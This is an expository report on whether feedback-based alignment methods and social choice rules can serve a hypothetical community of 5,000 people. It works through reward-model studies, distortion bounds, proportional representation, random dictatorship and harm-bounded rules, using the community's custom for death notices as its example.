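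To test this, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups with different preferences. They trained a single reward model on mixtures of the two groups' preferences and measured how often it agreed with each group.

| Majority to minority | Minority's share | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50% | 0.668 | 0.704 |
| 2:1 | 33% | 0.728 | 0.488 |
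| 6:1 | 14% | 0.724 | 0.452 |
| 10:1 | 9% | 0.716 | 0.420 |

Most of the loss in accuracy on the minority's choices happens by 2:1, where the reward model already does slightly worse than chance. At 10:1, it usually gives a higher score to the answer that the minority rejected. A developer could easily miss this, because overall accuracy on a test set with the same 10:1 mix would be 69 percent, the same as at 1:1.

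The effect on finished models is less clear. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the original model's. It judged the new answers better for the minority 52 percent of the time after policy training with the 1:1 reward model, and 45 percent of the time after training with the 10:1 reward model. The comparison used only 50 prompts, so the seven-point difference could be due to chance.

A minority of 9 percent is still much larger than a community of 5,000. The mixture formula suggests that accuracy for a much smaller group would level off at that of a reward model trained only on other people's preferences. That accuracy could be high on cooking questions and very low on death notices.

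### How much satisfaction can the average lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask in *Distortion of AI Alignment* whether feedback training serves people well even on average. They measure this by distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average satisfaction to the average satisfaction a method delivers. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 3 means some population gets only a third of the average satisfaction it could have had.

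In this model, each person's satisfaction with an answer lies between 0 and 1, and each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry curve. A number $k$ sets how steep the curves are, so someone comparing a perfect answer with a worthless one picks the perfect one with probability $1/(1+e^{-k})$. The number of comparisons is unlimited, so any distortion comes from the method or the kind of data rather than from a small sample.

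If each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

which is roughly $k/2$ when $k$ is large. Nash learning from human feedback achieves exactly this. It dispenses with scores and looks for a policy whose answers win at least half of their comparisons, on average, against those of any other permitted policy. RLHF does worse:

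| Method | Policy can choose any answer | Policy must stay near the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | about $k/2$ | about $k/2$ |
| RLHF | between about $k$ and about $k^2/4$ | can grow exponentially with $k$ |

For some ways of choosing which answers to pair, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit. To set a value for $k$, Gölz and colleagues suppose that people pick a worthless answer over a perfect one 1 percent of the time. This makes $k$ about 4.6 and the guarantee for Nash learning about 2.34. With a free choice of answers, the upper limit for RLHF would be about 5.5.

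The proof that some distortion is unavoidable relies on a small group with a strong preference. Suppose $k$ is 4.6, and 2.3 percent of people get full satisfaction from one special answer and none from any other. Everyone else gets 0.01 from each ordinary answer and nothing from the special one. Raters then split 50 to 50 on every pair of answers, so no method can find the special answer from the data, although it would give 2.34 times as much average satisfaction as any other.

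The same construction works for smaller groups, but only if everyone else cares correspondingly less. For 5,000 people in 8.2 billion, other people's stake would have to be about one four-millionth of the community's. In more ordinary cases, a method could give the community nothing and lower average satisfaction by less than one millionth on the 0-to-1 scale. Low distortion therefore offers a very small community almost no protection. Gölz and colleagues describe high average satisfaction as necessary but not sufficient. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that Nash learning's guarantee for the whole population does not extend to subgroups.

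RLHF's errors can even favour a tiny minority. In another construction, nearly everyone loves one kind of answer, mildly likes an acceptable one and gets nothing from a niche one. A tiny minority, 0.045 percent of the population when $k$ is 10, wants only the niche answer. Raters mostly see the acceptable and niche answers paired with the favourite, and both almost always lose. The niche answer loses slightly less often because the minority prefers it, so it gets a higher score than the acceptable one. If the starting model almost never writes the favourite and the policy can't move far, RLHF selects the niche answer, and average satisfaction is about 1/220 of what the acceptable answer would give. The example is contrived, but it shows that a pooled reward model can misrepresent the majority's preferences as well.

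### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

In the example with an opposed majority, the notice with the name won 89.92 percent of comparisons. That figure could come from identical raters who each choose that notice 89.92 percent of the time, or from a population in which 10.08 percent always choose the name-free notice and everyone else always chooses the one with the name. With one anonymous comparison per person, a developer can't tell these populations apart, however many comparisons there are.

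Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices reveal the average preference but not how much of the disagreement is lasting or how many raters had no preference. An even split could mean that everyone is inconsistent, that half the raters firmly oppose the other half, or that nobody cares. A developer might sensibly ignore inconsistency, personalise answers for two opposed camps, and ask a different question if nobody cares, but the data don't show which response fits.

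*Position: Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure* (2026) reports a simulation in which an overall average hid the split between two groups with opposite preferences. The pooled model's mean squared error was 0.008 for the population as a whole but 0.06 to 0.07 within each group.

Saravanan and colleagues show that asking the same rater the same question twice separates lasting disagreement from inconsistency, because people with lasting differences disagree with each other more often than with themselves. But for a group of 0.1 percent facing an indifferent majority, these two rates of disagreement differ by only 0.05 percentage points, and a developer would need about 3.84 million repeated pairs to detect the difference.

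Letting raters abstain makes a small group's preference much easier to detect. If all the indifferent raters abstained, only the community's choices would remain. Six members choosing the name-free notice six times out of six would then be fairly strong evidence of a shared preference, and about 6,000 randomly chosen raters would include, on average, six members of a group that makes up 0.1 percent of the population. Without abstentions, detecting the same preference takes 3.84 million comparisons. The benefit disappears if indifferent raters choose anyway, or if the raters assumed to be indifferent have preferences of their own.

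Repeating a question can also reveal how strongly people feel. Someone with a mild preference for A might pick it 52 times in 100, while someone who strongly prefers B picks B every time. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, prove that the number of repeats needed per person and task grows only with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in average satisfaction the developer wants to detect. But in their guarantees, the number of people and tasks to sample still grows at least as fast as $1/\Delta^2$. Repeats therefore help much more with measuring how strongly people feel than with detecting rare preferences. The proof also assumes that each answer is independent of the earlier ones, which is doubtful when people remember what they chose. Existing data rarely include enough answers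 per person to try this. The public voting site LM Arena, for example, had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each.

The reward model can also give each answer a range of scores, with a wide range being a sign that raters may be applying different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on a dataset in which half the comparisons rewarded helpfulness and half rewarded harmlessness. In one version of the method, the answers explained 53 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 89 and 77 percent when the researchers trained on each half separately. The method had detected a hidden division between two equal halves, but a division between 99.9 percent of raters and 0.1 percent would barely widen the range.

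### Outweighed or erased

A group is outweighed when its comparisons move the scores but other people's comparisons move them further in the opposite direction. This describes the minorities of 9 to 33 percent in the experiments by Chakraborty and colleagues, and in principle any group whose comparisons enter the loss. Each comparison an outweighed group adds helps it somewhat. In the example with an opposed majority, the two notices would score equally if the community made half of the comparisons about naming the dead.

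"Erased" is accurate when the group's preference has no effect on the scores. This happens if no member is a rater, if a majority vote on each pair discards the members' choices before fitting, or if the reward model represents the two notices identically. The word also fairly describes a trained model that writes the group's preferred answer once in three billion attempts, even though the group's comparisons did affect the reward model's scores.

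For the 5,000, the difference between the two words is mostly theoretical. If they supplied comparisons in proportion to their numbers, they would lower the win rate of the notice with the name from 90 percent to 89.99995 percent. A developer who deleted all the community's comparisons and retrained the reward model could not distinguish the result from chance variation. Pooling also removes the record of who made each choice, so nobody could later find the community's comparisons and give them more weight.

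## Do trained models in fact serve small communities worse?

The formulas predict that a very small group will have almost no influence on a pooled reward model. In tests of finished models, smaller and less documented communities do get worse results, although few of the tests cover groups as small as a few thousand people. Comparisons of models before and after feedback training suggest that it is only part of the cause and that much of the problem starts earlier.

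### Reddit communities

The widest test, *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026), poses 12,149 questions built from 6,919 subreddits to 17 models. Subreddits are themed discussion boards on the website Reddit, where users vote comments up or down. A typical question consists of a real post and about four real comments on it. GPT-4o wrote a profile of each community from its 50 most upvoted posts, so the tested models did not need prior knowledge of the community. Votes determine the correct answers. Reddit publishes only upvotes minus downvotes, so Lin and Wei estimated the separate counts.

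| Task | What the model has to do | Best result | Lowest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference identification | Pick the comment the community liked best | DeepSeek-V3, 40.3% | Llama 3.1 8B, 29.6% |
| Preference distribution | Estimate how approval divides among the comments | Grok-4, rank correlation 0.17 | DeepSeek-R1, 0.01 |
| Community identification | Match a pattern of votes to the right community | GPT-4o, 84.3% | DeepSeek-R1, 29.2% |
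| Community-consistent generation | Write a reply that fits the community | DeepSeek-R1, rating 812 | InternLM3 8B, rating −509 |

Random guessing among four comments would be right about 25 percent of the time, so 40.3 percent is a modest gain for a model given the community's profile in its prompt. The 84.3 percent for community identification is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4o was probably matching topics and vocabulary. It kept 92 percent of its accuracy when Lin and Wei withheld the votes and left only the text. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the best replies but came last in two other tasks. Lin and Wei attribute this to reasoning models' trouble with rigid classification, but their limit of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) per answer may also have cut the model's reasoning short.

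Lin and Wei's graph shows that accuracy fell as subscriber numbers fell. They call the drop significant but give no figure for it and no minimum community size. They think models align better with communities that supply more data, but noisy votes could explain part of the drop. Suppose 60 percent of a subreddit's members prefer the first of two comments. That comment will win 68 percent of the time if five members vote, and almost always if 500 do. Even a model that predicted members' preferences perfectly would therefore seem less accurate for smaller communities. The benchmark also averages fewer than two questions per subreddit, too few to measure how well a model serves any one subreddit.

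Lin and Wei compared a subreddit's basic description, the GPT-4o profile and raw conversations, and all the models they tested this way did better with richer material. The 5,000 could benefit in the same way, but only if somebody had written down how they talk about the dead and put that text in the prompt.

Subreddits are useful because there are thousands of them, many are small, and their members share norms about what counts as a good answer. But people join a subreddit by clicking a button, often because of a hobby, and outsiders can vote there. An ethnic, religious or linguistic community includes people who never post, and it may keep its most important norms offline and in another language. A subreddit also has a public written record, which models may well have seen in pre-training. The results are therefore more likely to overstate than understate how well models would do with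 a people of 5,000 who have no forum of their own.

### Peoples, languages and faiths

Tests that compare cultures find large gaps, but mostly for large populations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models correctly answered 79 percent of questions about everyday US culture and 12 percent of questions about Ethiopian culture. *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice* (2026) tested 14 models in Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur, and the models scored lowest on knowledge of the minorities' own cultures. Each of these languages has millions of speakers. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) covers 14 religions and includes the Bahá'ís, Latter-day Saints and Jehovah's Witnesses to represent smaller groups, but these also have millions of members.

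*Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) includes communities much closer in size to the 5,000. It covers 2,191 languages with practically no digital text, including Bora, which roughly 3,000 people speak in the western Amazon. Every model tested was more accurate on languages with a larger digital presence. But the questions are about facts about the languages, so correct answers don't show whether a model responds the way Bora speakers want.

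### Whose opinions do reward models favour?

A reward model shows more directly what feedback training encourages than a finished model's answers do, because those answers reflect everything the developers did. The main test builds on 2023 work by Santurkar and colleagues, who turned Pew Research Center surveys into a dataset called OpinionQA and used it to study whose opinions language models reflect. The dataset covers 493 questions and 60 demographic groups in the United States.

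Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models. Each model scored every possible answer to a question. Elle converted the scores into percentages and measured how close they were to the percentages of each group that chose each answer. Some models were closer to all the groups than other models were, but the models tended to rank the groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views were among those they matched worst.

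This ranking does not prove that the raters were Southerners. If a reward model gives the possible answers similar scores, the conversion gives them similar percentages, which look more like the responses of a divided group than those of a group whose members agree. This effect could explain why strongly ideological groups did badly, and it would also make any community with a firm shared norm look badly served.

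Elle also tried to fix the mismatch by prompting. One prompt described the user's background, another told the reward model to answer as a member of the group, and a third stated group membership as a survey question and answer. The effects were small (0.06 to 0.15 on a standard scale), and most reward models matched the target group better without these prompts, plausibly because training comparisons rarely include information about the user. If so, mentioning our rater's community in a training prompt would not by itself raise the score of the name-free notice.

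Elle collected most of the data in 2024 from reward models that are now old. The groups are also broad, and a national survey would probably include no one from a community of 5,000.

### What happens when the raters change?

Differences between raters carry over into trained models. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 model replies to prompts about gender. At least two people rated each reply on five-point scales for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness, and they disagreed in 85 percent of cases. The researchers then used DPO to train seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on different subsets of the ratings.

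Models trained on women's ratings were 3.4 percentage points less toxic than models trained on men's. Models scored 5 points higher on emotional awareness when trained on liberals' ratings rather than conservatives', and 4.7 points higher when trained on White raters' ratings rather than Black raters'. GPT-4o-mini scored the results, so the emotional awareness scores depend on its standard. Black raters had given the original replies higher marks for emotional awareness than White raters had, and a judge that applied Black raters' standard might have ranked the trained models differently.

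In another experiment, Ali and colleagues kept the same raters but changed the method for combining their conflicting ratings. Lower numbers mean a larger reduction in toxicity compared with the untrained model.

| What the researchers did with conflicting ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Took the average | −0.229 |
| Took a majority vote | −0.158 |
| Picked one rating at random | −0.146 |
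| Used only replies on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than majority voting did. This is good evidence that majority votes discard useful information, but weak evidence that preserving disagreement helps small groups. Averaging did nearly as well, even though it also merges the ratings into a single number. A model can also become less toxic without satisfying the people who had been outvoted. All the groups in the study are large, and a rating from one member of the 5,000 would be one of 5,475 entries on each scale.

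### Is feedback training to blame?

A model may serve a community badly because little text by or about its members exists, because feedback training averages their preferences away, or because nobody tests for the problem and fixes it. Many studies can't separate these causes. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), for example, compares 14 languages and finds that GPT-4o does better in those with more web text. The correlation is 0.85 for classifying topics and 0.64 for translation. But a language with little web text probably also has few raters and few tests.

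A better approach is to compare a base model, which has had only pre-training, with the same model after post-training. Some problems hardly change with post-training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) examined stereotyped preferences in three small models and found much the same internal patterns before and after. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026), models imitating people gave too little weight to race, by 10.8 points, and to religion, by 5.3 points. Post-training changed neither figure by more than 0.6 points.

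Pre-training also affects the reward model, because developers normally build it from a language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on identical comparisons but started from different language models. Those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love". Removing most of this difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and a similar gap between models built on Alibaba's Qwen and the other two remained even then. If broad values are this persistent, a few comparisons about naming the dead are unlikely to overcome a base model's tendency to name them.

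Other losses do appear during post-training. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) divides the variety in a model's answers when it imitates survey respondents by the variety in the respondents' own answers. For the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio was about 1.2 for both Western and non-Western populations. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, it fell to 0.81 for Western populations and 0.43 for non-Western ones. The gap persisted through DPO and reinforcement learning. In the worst case, a trained model kept 11 percent of the variety among 660 Nigerian respondents.

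This is the clearest evidence that post-training can harm some populations more than others, but the gap opened before the model had learned from any comparisons. In all but one model family, average errors were also broadly similar for Western and non-Western populations. The models mainly lost the variety of views within non-Western populations, a loss that would have little effect on a community whose members all agree.

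Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, also found that supervised fine-tuning has the largest effect on a model's values. In one model, it raised the probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 38 percentage points, and most of the change came in the first tenth of training. Later training on comparisons between answers usually changed values much less, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets express nearly the same values. Training did change the model when the researchers used comparisons with a clear contrast in values. Feedback training may therefore do little for a small community because it leaves earlier defaults in place.

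Training can also make an imbalance worse. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on mixtures of opinions from two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, and varied the mixture in steps of 10 percent. On topics the training covered, models that answered directly favoured the larger group by more than its share of the data. This effect was strong with both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Models that reasoned before answering came much closer to the actual shares. Once a model leaned towards one group, DPO on an even mixture barely moved it, so representing groups equally late in training may not undo an earlier imbalance. The smallest minority in these mixtures was 10 percent.

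Post-training can make a model less likely to express what it knows about a group without removing that knowledge. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 questions about economics. When the models answered as individual Americans, the base models came closer to the real spread of opinion in every comparison, and the post-trained versions made differences between groups look about twice as large as they are. But when asked for the percentages directly, two of the three post-trained models did better than their base versions. The groups were again large, including Republicans and Protestants.

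A member of the community of 5,000 also needs the model to follow her custom when she explains it. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) found that training a model towards one perspective made it worse at following the opposite one on request. This held for supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO. Unlike ordinary post-training, the experiment deliberately trained models towards a single perspective.

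The role of weak evaluation is the hardest to isolate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* argues that benchmarks centred on English leave other languages understudied and poorly optimised. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) reports that models can pass multiple-choice tests by matching patterns, while human judges found severe gaps in the models' cultural knowledge, even in English. Better tests would expose such gaps, but no study here checks whether developers would then close them.

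When a custom hardly appears in writing, the lack of text is probably enough to explain why a model writes a bad death notice, since feedback training can't suppress knowledge the model never had. A researcher could check this by asking a base model and its post-trained version for the notice, first without an explanation of the custom and then with one. If both models failed without the explanation and succeeded with it, the main problem would be missing knowledge. If only the base model succeeded after the custom was explained, the problem would be post-training. None of these studies includes that test for a community of a few thousand people.

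## What does social choice theory guarantee to a very small minority?

With better data and tests, a developer could learn what the 5,000 want, but would still need a rule for deciding when they get it. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of rules that turn individual preferences into collective decisions. Much of it concerns guarantees, meaning results a group can count on however everyone else votes. Such a guarantee would be useful to a group too small to have much effect on an average.

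### Majority rule and equal votes

When there are two options, majority rule guarantees victory to any united group with more than half the votes and nothing to anyone else. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) gives an example in which a fixed 51 percent vote alike in every round and win every decision, while the other 49 percent can at most break ties. A group that keeps losing this way is called a persistent minority. The 5,000 are a persistent minority on only a few subjects, since they presumably want much the same recipes and spreadsheet formulas as other people.

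Counting every vote equally doesn't protect a very small minority from being outvoted. Theorists call a rule anonymous if the result depends only on the ballots and not on who cast them. Under an anonymous rule, a developer can't count a minority member's vote as half a vote, but majority rule and a pooled reward model are both anonymous.

Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model that scores answers by adding up fixed numerical features can give the lower score to an answer that every rater prefers. This can happen because the same few parameters also have to fit all the other comparisons.

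*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Arrow's theorem, the best-known result in the field, to RLHF. Under the theorem, no rule for ranking three or more answers can always produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, order each pair of answers without regard to the others, and avoid making one person a dictator. Every method therefore violates at least one of these conditions. Borda count, for example, lets a third answer change the order of two others. But none of the four conditions protects a minority, so even a rule that met them all could still ignore the 5,000.

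### Places in proportion to numbers

A developer could ask a panel of 1,000 people to choose 75 principles for a constitution. Each panellist would approve as many candidate principles as they like, and the 75 with the most approvals would win. Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014) point out in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* that under this rule, 51 percent of the voters can fill every place by approving the same 75.

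Their alternative is a condition called justified representation. With $n$ voters and $k$ places, a result fails the condition if some group of at least

$$\frac{n}{k}$$

voters all approve the same candidate and yet none of them approves anything that won. This number is the proportional quota. For 75 places and a panel of 1,000 it is 13.3, so 14 people are enough. If the whole world voted, it would be about 109 million.

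| Places | Quota in a panel of 1,000 | Quota in a country of one million | Quota in a world of 8.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100,000 | 820 million |
| 75 | 14 | 13,334 | 109 million |
| 200 | 5 | 5,000 | 41 million |
| 1.64 million | 1 | 1 | 5,000 |

A worldwide vote would guarantee the community a principle only if the constitution had at least 1.64 million principles. Even in a country of one million people, the community would fall well short of the quota that guarantees one of 75 places.

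Aziz and colleagues prove that some result always meets the condition. Proportional approval voting, which the Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele proposed in the 19th century, finds such a result. Each voter adds one point to the total for the first winning principle she approves, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third, and so on. If 986 panellists approve the same 75 popular principles and 14 approve only a principle about mourning customs, the 75th popular principle would add 986/75, or 13.1 points. The mourning principle would add 14, so it would get a place. With only 13 supporters and 987 panellists approving the popular principles, it would add 13 points, less than the 13.2 from the 75th popular principle, and miss out.

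A developer could promise places to smaller groups, but not to all of them. *Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (2026) describes work by Becker and Frank on quotas below $n/k$ that depend on the votes actually cast. A quota of 5,000 would fail as a general promise, because the world's population could form 1.64 million separate groups of that size and the constitution has 75 places. Stronger guarantees for groups above the quota also have limits. The most natural one, called the core, rules out any result that a group would unanimously swap for a set of choices that fits within its share of the places. *The Complexity of Justified Representation with Additive Utilities* (2026) notes that in some elections no result satisfies the core.

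The guarantee has a gap that matters more to the 5,000 than its size threshold does. It doesn't help a group that agrees with other people about nearly everything to get the one thing it sees differently, because a group has a claim only if none of its members approves anything on the winning list. If the 14 also approve the 75 popular principles, which are about honesty, clear writing and the like, then swapping one of those for the mourning principle would still leave the 14 with 75 principles they approve, and everyone else with one fewer. Proportional approval voting therefore keeps the mourning principle out, and would even if 999 of the 1,000 panellists supported it.

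The 14 could get around this by leaving the popular principles off their ballots and relying on other voters to elect those principles. Any group that can predict the winners can manipulate the vote this way. *Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* considers accepting a weaker guarantee of proportionality in return for a rule that is harder to manipulate.

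Small groups do better when money is being shared. *The Complexity of Justified Representation with Additive Utilities* describes a budgeting version in which a united group with $x$ percent of the voters can claim projects worth $x$ percent of the budget. If a developer spent $100 million this way, the community's share would be $61. That might pay one member to write a few example notices, which is more than the community could get from a fair share of 75 places.

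### Taking turns

A developer could also share out decisions over time. Chandak and colleagues study rules for long series of decisions under which a group with 20 percent of the votes gets its way in at least 20 percent of rounds if its members agree in every round. If they agree in only half the rounds, the guarantee falls to 10 percent of all rounds. The researchers show that one rule, based on Lars Edvard Phragmén's work, can provide a version of this guarantee while deciding each round as it comes.

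If the developer treated every death notice as a round, the 5,000 would be due one notice in 1.64 million. If the rounds also included recipes and spreadsheets, the 5,000 might be due no death notices, because any decision a group's members approve of counts towards the group's share, even if everyone else approves of it too.

Chandak and colleagues tried their rules on data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. They trained one model per country to predict its people's choices, then had the models vote on new cases. Voting produced results that were spread more evenly across countries than those of a single model trained on everyone, at least where the countries disagreed. But each country's model had one vote regardless of population, so the experiment tests equality between countries more than proportionality between people. The 5,000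 would benefit only if they had their own model in the vote.

### Drawing one person at random

Random dictatorship picks one person by lottery and gives the answer that person likes best. A group with share $s$ therefore gets its answer with probability $s$, and there is no minimum size. A fifth of the population has a substantial chance, one in five. The 5,000 have one chance in 1.64 million, so a member who asked for one death notice a day would wait about 4,500 years, on average, for one that followed the custom.

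In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026) assume that each person's satisfaction is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and prove that nobody can then gain under this method by misreporting their preferences. They also show that a developer can reproduce the lottery's average effect, exactly or as closely as desired, with a single model instead of one per person.

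The paper also proves that, in the worst case, random dictatorship delivers a vanishingly small fraction of the best achievable average satisfaction. This happens when one person or a small group cares intensely about something and nearly everyone else leans weakly the other way, which could easily describe the 5,000 and the names of their dead. This pattern did not generally arise in the paper's four datasets, which cover kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. Random dictatorship also gives outrageous preferences the same weight as customs. If one person in 10,000 wanted the model to mock the dead, one notice in 10,000 would do so.

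Ordinary feedback training can act like this lottery. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if a model picks between two answers with the reward model's own probabilities, the average result is the same as letting a randomly chosen rater pick each time. The resemblance ends when policy training pushes hard towards the higher score. Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that raters can manipulate the process. Raters who are unsure choose inconsistently, so a rater can gain influence by pretending to be certain and always picking the same side.

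### Population-proportional alignment

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to get the lottery's proportionality from ordinary comparisons in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. They sort people by their favourite answer and propose two axioms. Let $s_k$ be the share of people whose favourite is answer $y_k$. The first axiom, population-proportional alignment, requires

$$\pi(y_k) \geq \alpha\, s_k$$

for some $\alpha$ above zero, which may depend on the population. At $\alpha = 1$, every answer appears at least as often as its supporters' share. The second, population-bounded manipulability, limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. Whatever the group does, its answer's probability must stay below

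$$\gamma\, s_k + (1-\gamma)$$

for some fixed $\gamma$ above zero, so only a group that includes everybody can make its favourite certain.

RLHF and Nash learning fail both. If 51 percent of people prefer one answer and 49 percent prefer the other, both methods give the first answer every time, unless training penalizes moving away from the starting model. The 49 percent get no share of the answers, so no positive $\alpha$ works. A group can also secure its first choice by misreporting its preferences. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a group of 45 percent ranks B first, A second and C last, and A has the highest Borda count. By pretending to rank A last, the group makes B win with certainty.

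Random dictatorship satisfies both axioms perfectly, but a developer can't run it from pooled comparisons. Kim and colleagues show why with two populations.

| Population | Rankings, best answer first |
|---|---|
| First | One-third A, B, C; one-third B, A, C; one-third C, A, B |
| Second | Two-thirds A, B, C; one-third C, B, A |

Suppose that in each of two populations, A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, all by two to one. B could still be the favourite of a third of the first population and of nobody in the second. Pairwise data therefore can't show how large a group favours each option.

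They can set a ceiling, though. Everyone whose favourite is B picks it in every comparison, so B's supporters can't outnumber the people who chose B in its worst contest. Call this lowest win rate $u_k$. Kim and colleagues' algorithm gives each answer a probability in proportion to its ceiling:

$$\pi(y_k) = \frac{u_k}{\sum_j u_j}$$

In the example, the ceilings are two-thirds for A and one-third each for B and C. Dividing each ceiling by their sum, four-thirds, means A appears half the time and B and C a quarter each. In either population, every group gets at least three-quarters of its share. In general, the guaranteed fraction is one divided by the sum of the ceilings, which a developer can calculate from the data. With $M$ answers, no method that uses only pairwise comparisons can guarantee groups more than $2/M$ of their shares in every population.

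With only two answers, the ceilings add up to one and the guarantee is exact, so the 5,000 are guaranteed the name-free version of the death notice one time in 1.64 million. They may get it more often because the ceiling also counts other people who pick that version by mistake or on a whim, but this extra probability does not come from the community. The protection against manipulation is also loose for tiny groups. In the worst case the bound is $(1+s_k)/2$, so the theorem rules out a tiny faction getting its answer much more than 50 percent of the time, but it does not rule out smaller gains from manipulation.

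Proportionality can work against the majority, because no rule can satisfy the first axiom and also always choose an answer that beats every other one head to head. Kim and colleagues tested this trade-off on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF's recommendation beat a randomly chosen film 78 percent of the time but gave some groups none of their proportional share. The new algorithm gave every group at least 49 percent of its share, and its recommendations beat a random film 60 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model on 52,000 prompts with simulated raters split 80 to 20. When the groups differed over whether answers should be friendly, the worse-served group got 50 percent of its share with the new algorithm and 38 percent with DPO. When they differed over the level of expertise, it got 14 percent with the new algorithm and 13 percent with DPO. A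 20 percent minority is far larger than one in 1.64 million, for which even a fully proportional share would be close to nothing.

### Rules that ignore or soften group size

A rule has to depart from proportionality to give the 5,000 more than this. Maximin departs furthest, choosing the option under which the worst-off group does best, so a group's size has no effect. If the notice with the name gives members a satisfaction of 0 and everyone else 0.9, while the name-free notice gives members 1 and everyone else 0.6, maximin chooses the name-free notice for the whole world. It would do the same for any faction with the same scores. If a group gets 0.10 from one answer and 0.11 from another, and nobody scores below 0.11 under the second, maximin chooses the second however much satisfaction everyone else loses. It also rewards groups for exaggerating how badly off they are.

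A milder rule multiplies everyone's satisfaction together instead of adding it up, giving a product that economists call Nash welfare. Raising the satisfaction of all 5,000 members from 0.01 to 1 would increase the product as long as everyone else lost less than about three parts in a million of theirs, compared with about 0.6 parts in a million under a simple average. The product therefore favors the minority only slightly more than the average does, except when someone's satisfaction is exactly zero, which makes the whole product zero and gives that one person a veto.

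Both egalitarian rules require information about how satisfied people are. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person isn't enough to determine which answer such rules should choose, but that two are enough under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured.

Square-root weighting, an idea from debates about voting between countries of unequal size, gives each group a weight equal to the square root of its population. A country of 80 million has 16,000 times as many people as the community, but only about 126 times the weight. If the other 8.2 billion people belonged to 100 equal groups, the community would have about one part in 12,800 of the total weight. That is much more than its share of the population, one in 1.64 million, but still far below the one part in 75 that it needs for a place in the constitution.

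The weakness of square-root weighting is that a population can gain weight by splitting. If it splits into 100 equal groups, its combined weight is multiplied by ten. If everyone else in the world split into groups of 5,000, the community's share of the total weight would fall back to one in 1.64 million. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as a group, and that decision could matter more than the formula.

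### Reserved seats and vetoes

A reserved seat gives the community one of the 75 places regardless of its size. If that place is for a principle in the constitution, the community can write its custom into the text. If it is on a committee that votes on the text, the community's representative can explain the custom but can still be outvoted 74 to one.

Reserved seats are also scarce. The world has roughly 7,000 living languages, so 75 seats would cover about one in 93 language communities if all had an equal claim. The choice among them would be political, and well-connected groups would have an advantage over groups that nobody at the company had heard of.

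A veto gives a group more power than a seat does, because the group can block an answer no matter how many people want it. But vetoes can't be given to many groups. If 1,000 groups each had an independent 1 percent chance of objecting to a given answer, the chance that none objected would be about one in 23,000. Blocking an answer also doesn't always leave an acceptable one. In the ferry case, the community could veto any account that names the dead man, and his parents could veto any account that doesn't. Even a refusal to answer would favour the community, because it would omit his name. Any group with a veto could also use it to bargain, by threatening to block answers it doesn't mind unless it gets something it wants.

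### Limits on harm

Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a more selective form of protection, a harm-bounded rule that maximises average satisfaction on condition that nobody falls below a set floor. The result is the usual weighted average, but with extra weight for people who would otherwise fall below their floor. The method also works for groups, and the floor is equally firm whether a group has 5,000 members or five billion.

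If satisfaction is measured against a model that chooses between two answers at random, one natural floor is zero, meaning that nobody does worse than they would under that model. A developer could also cap each person's loss at a fixed fraction of the best result available to them, or require that everyone do at least as well as under random dictatorship.

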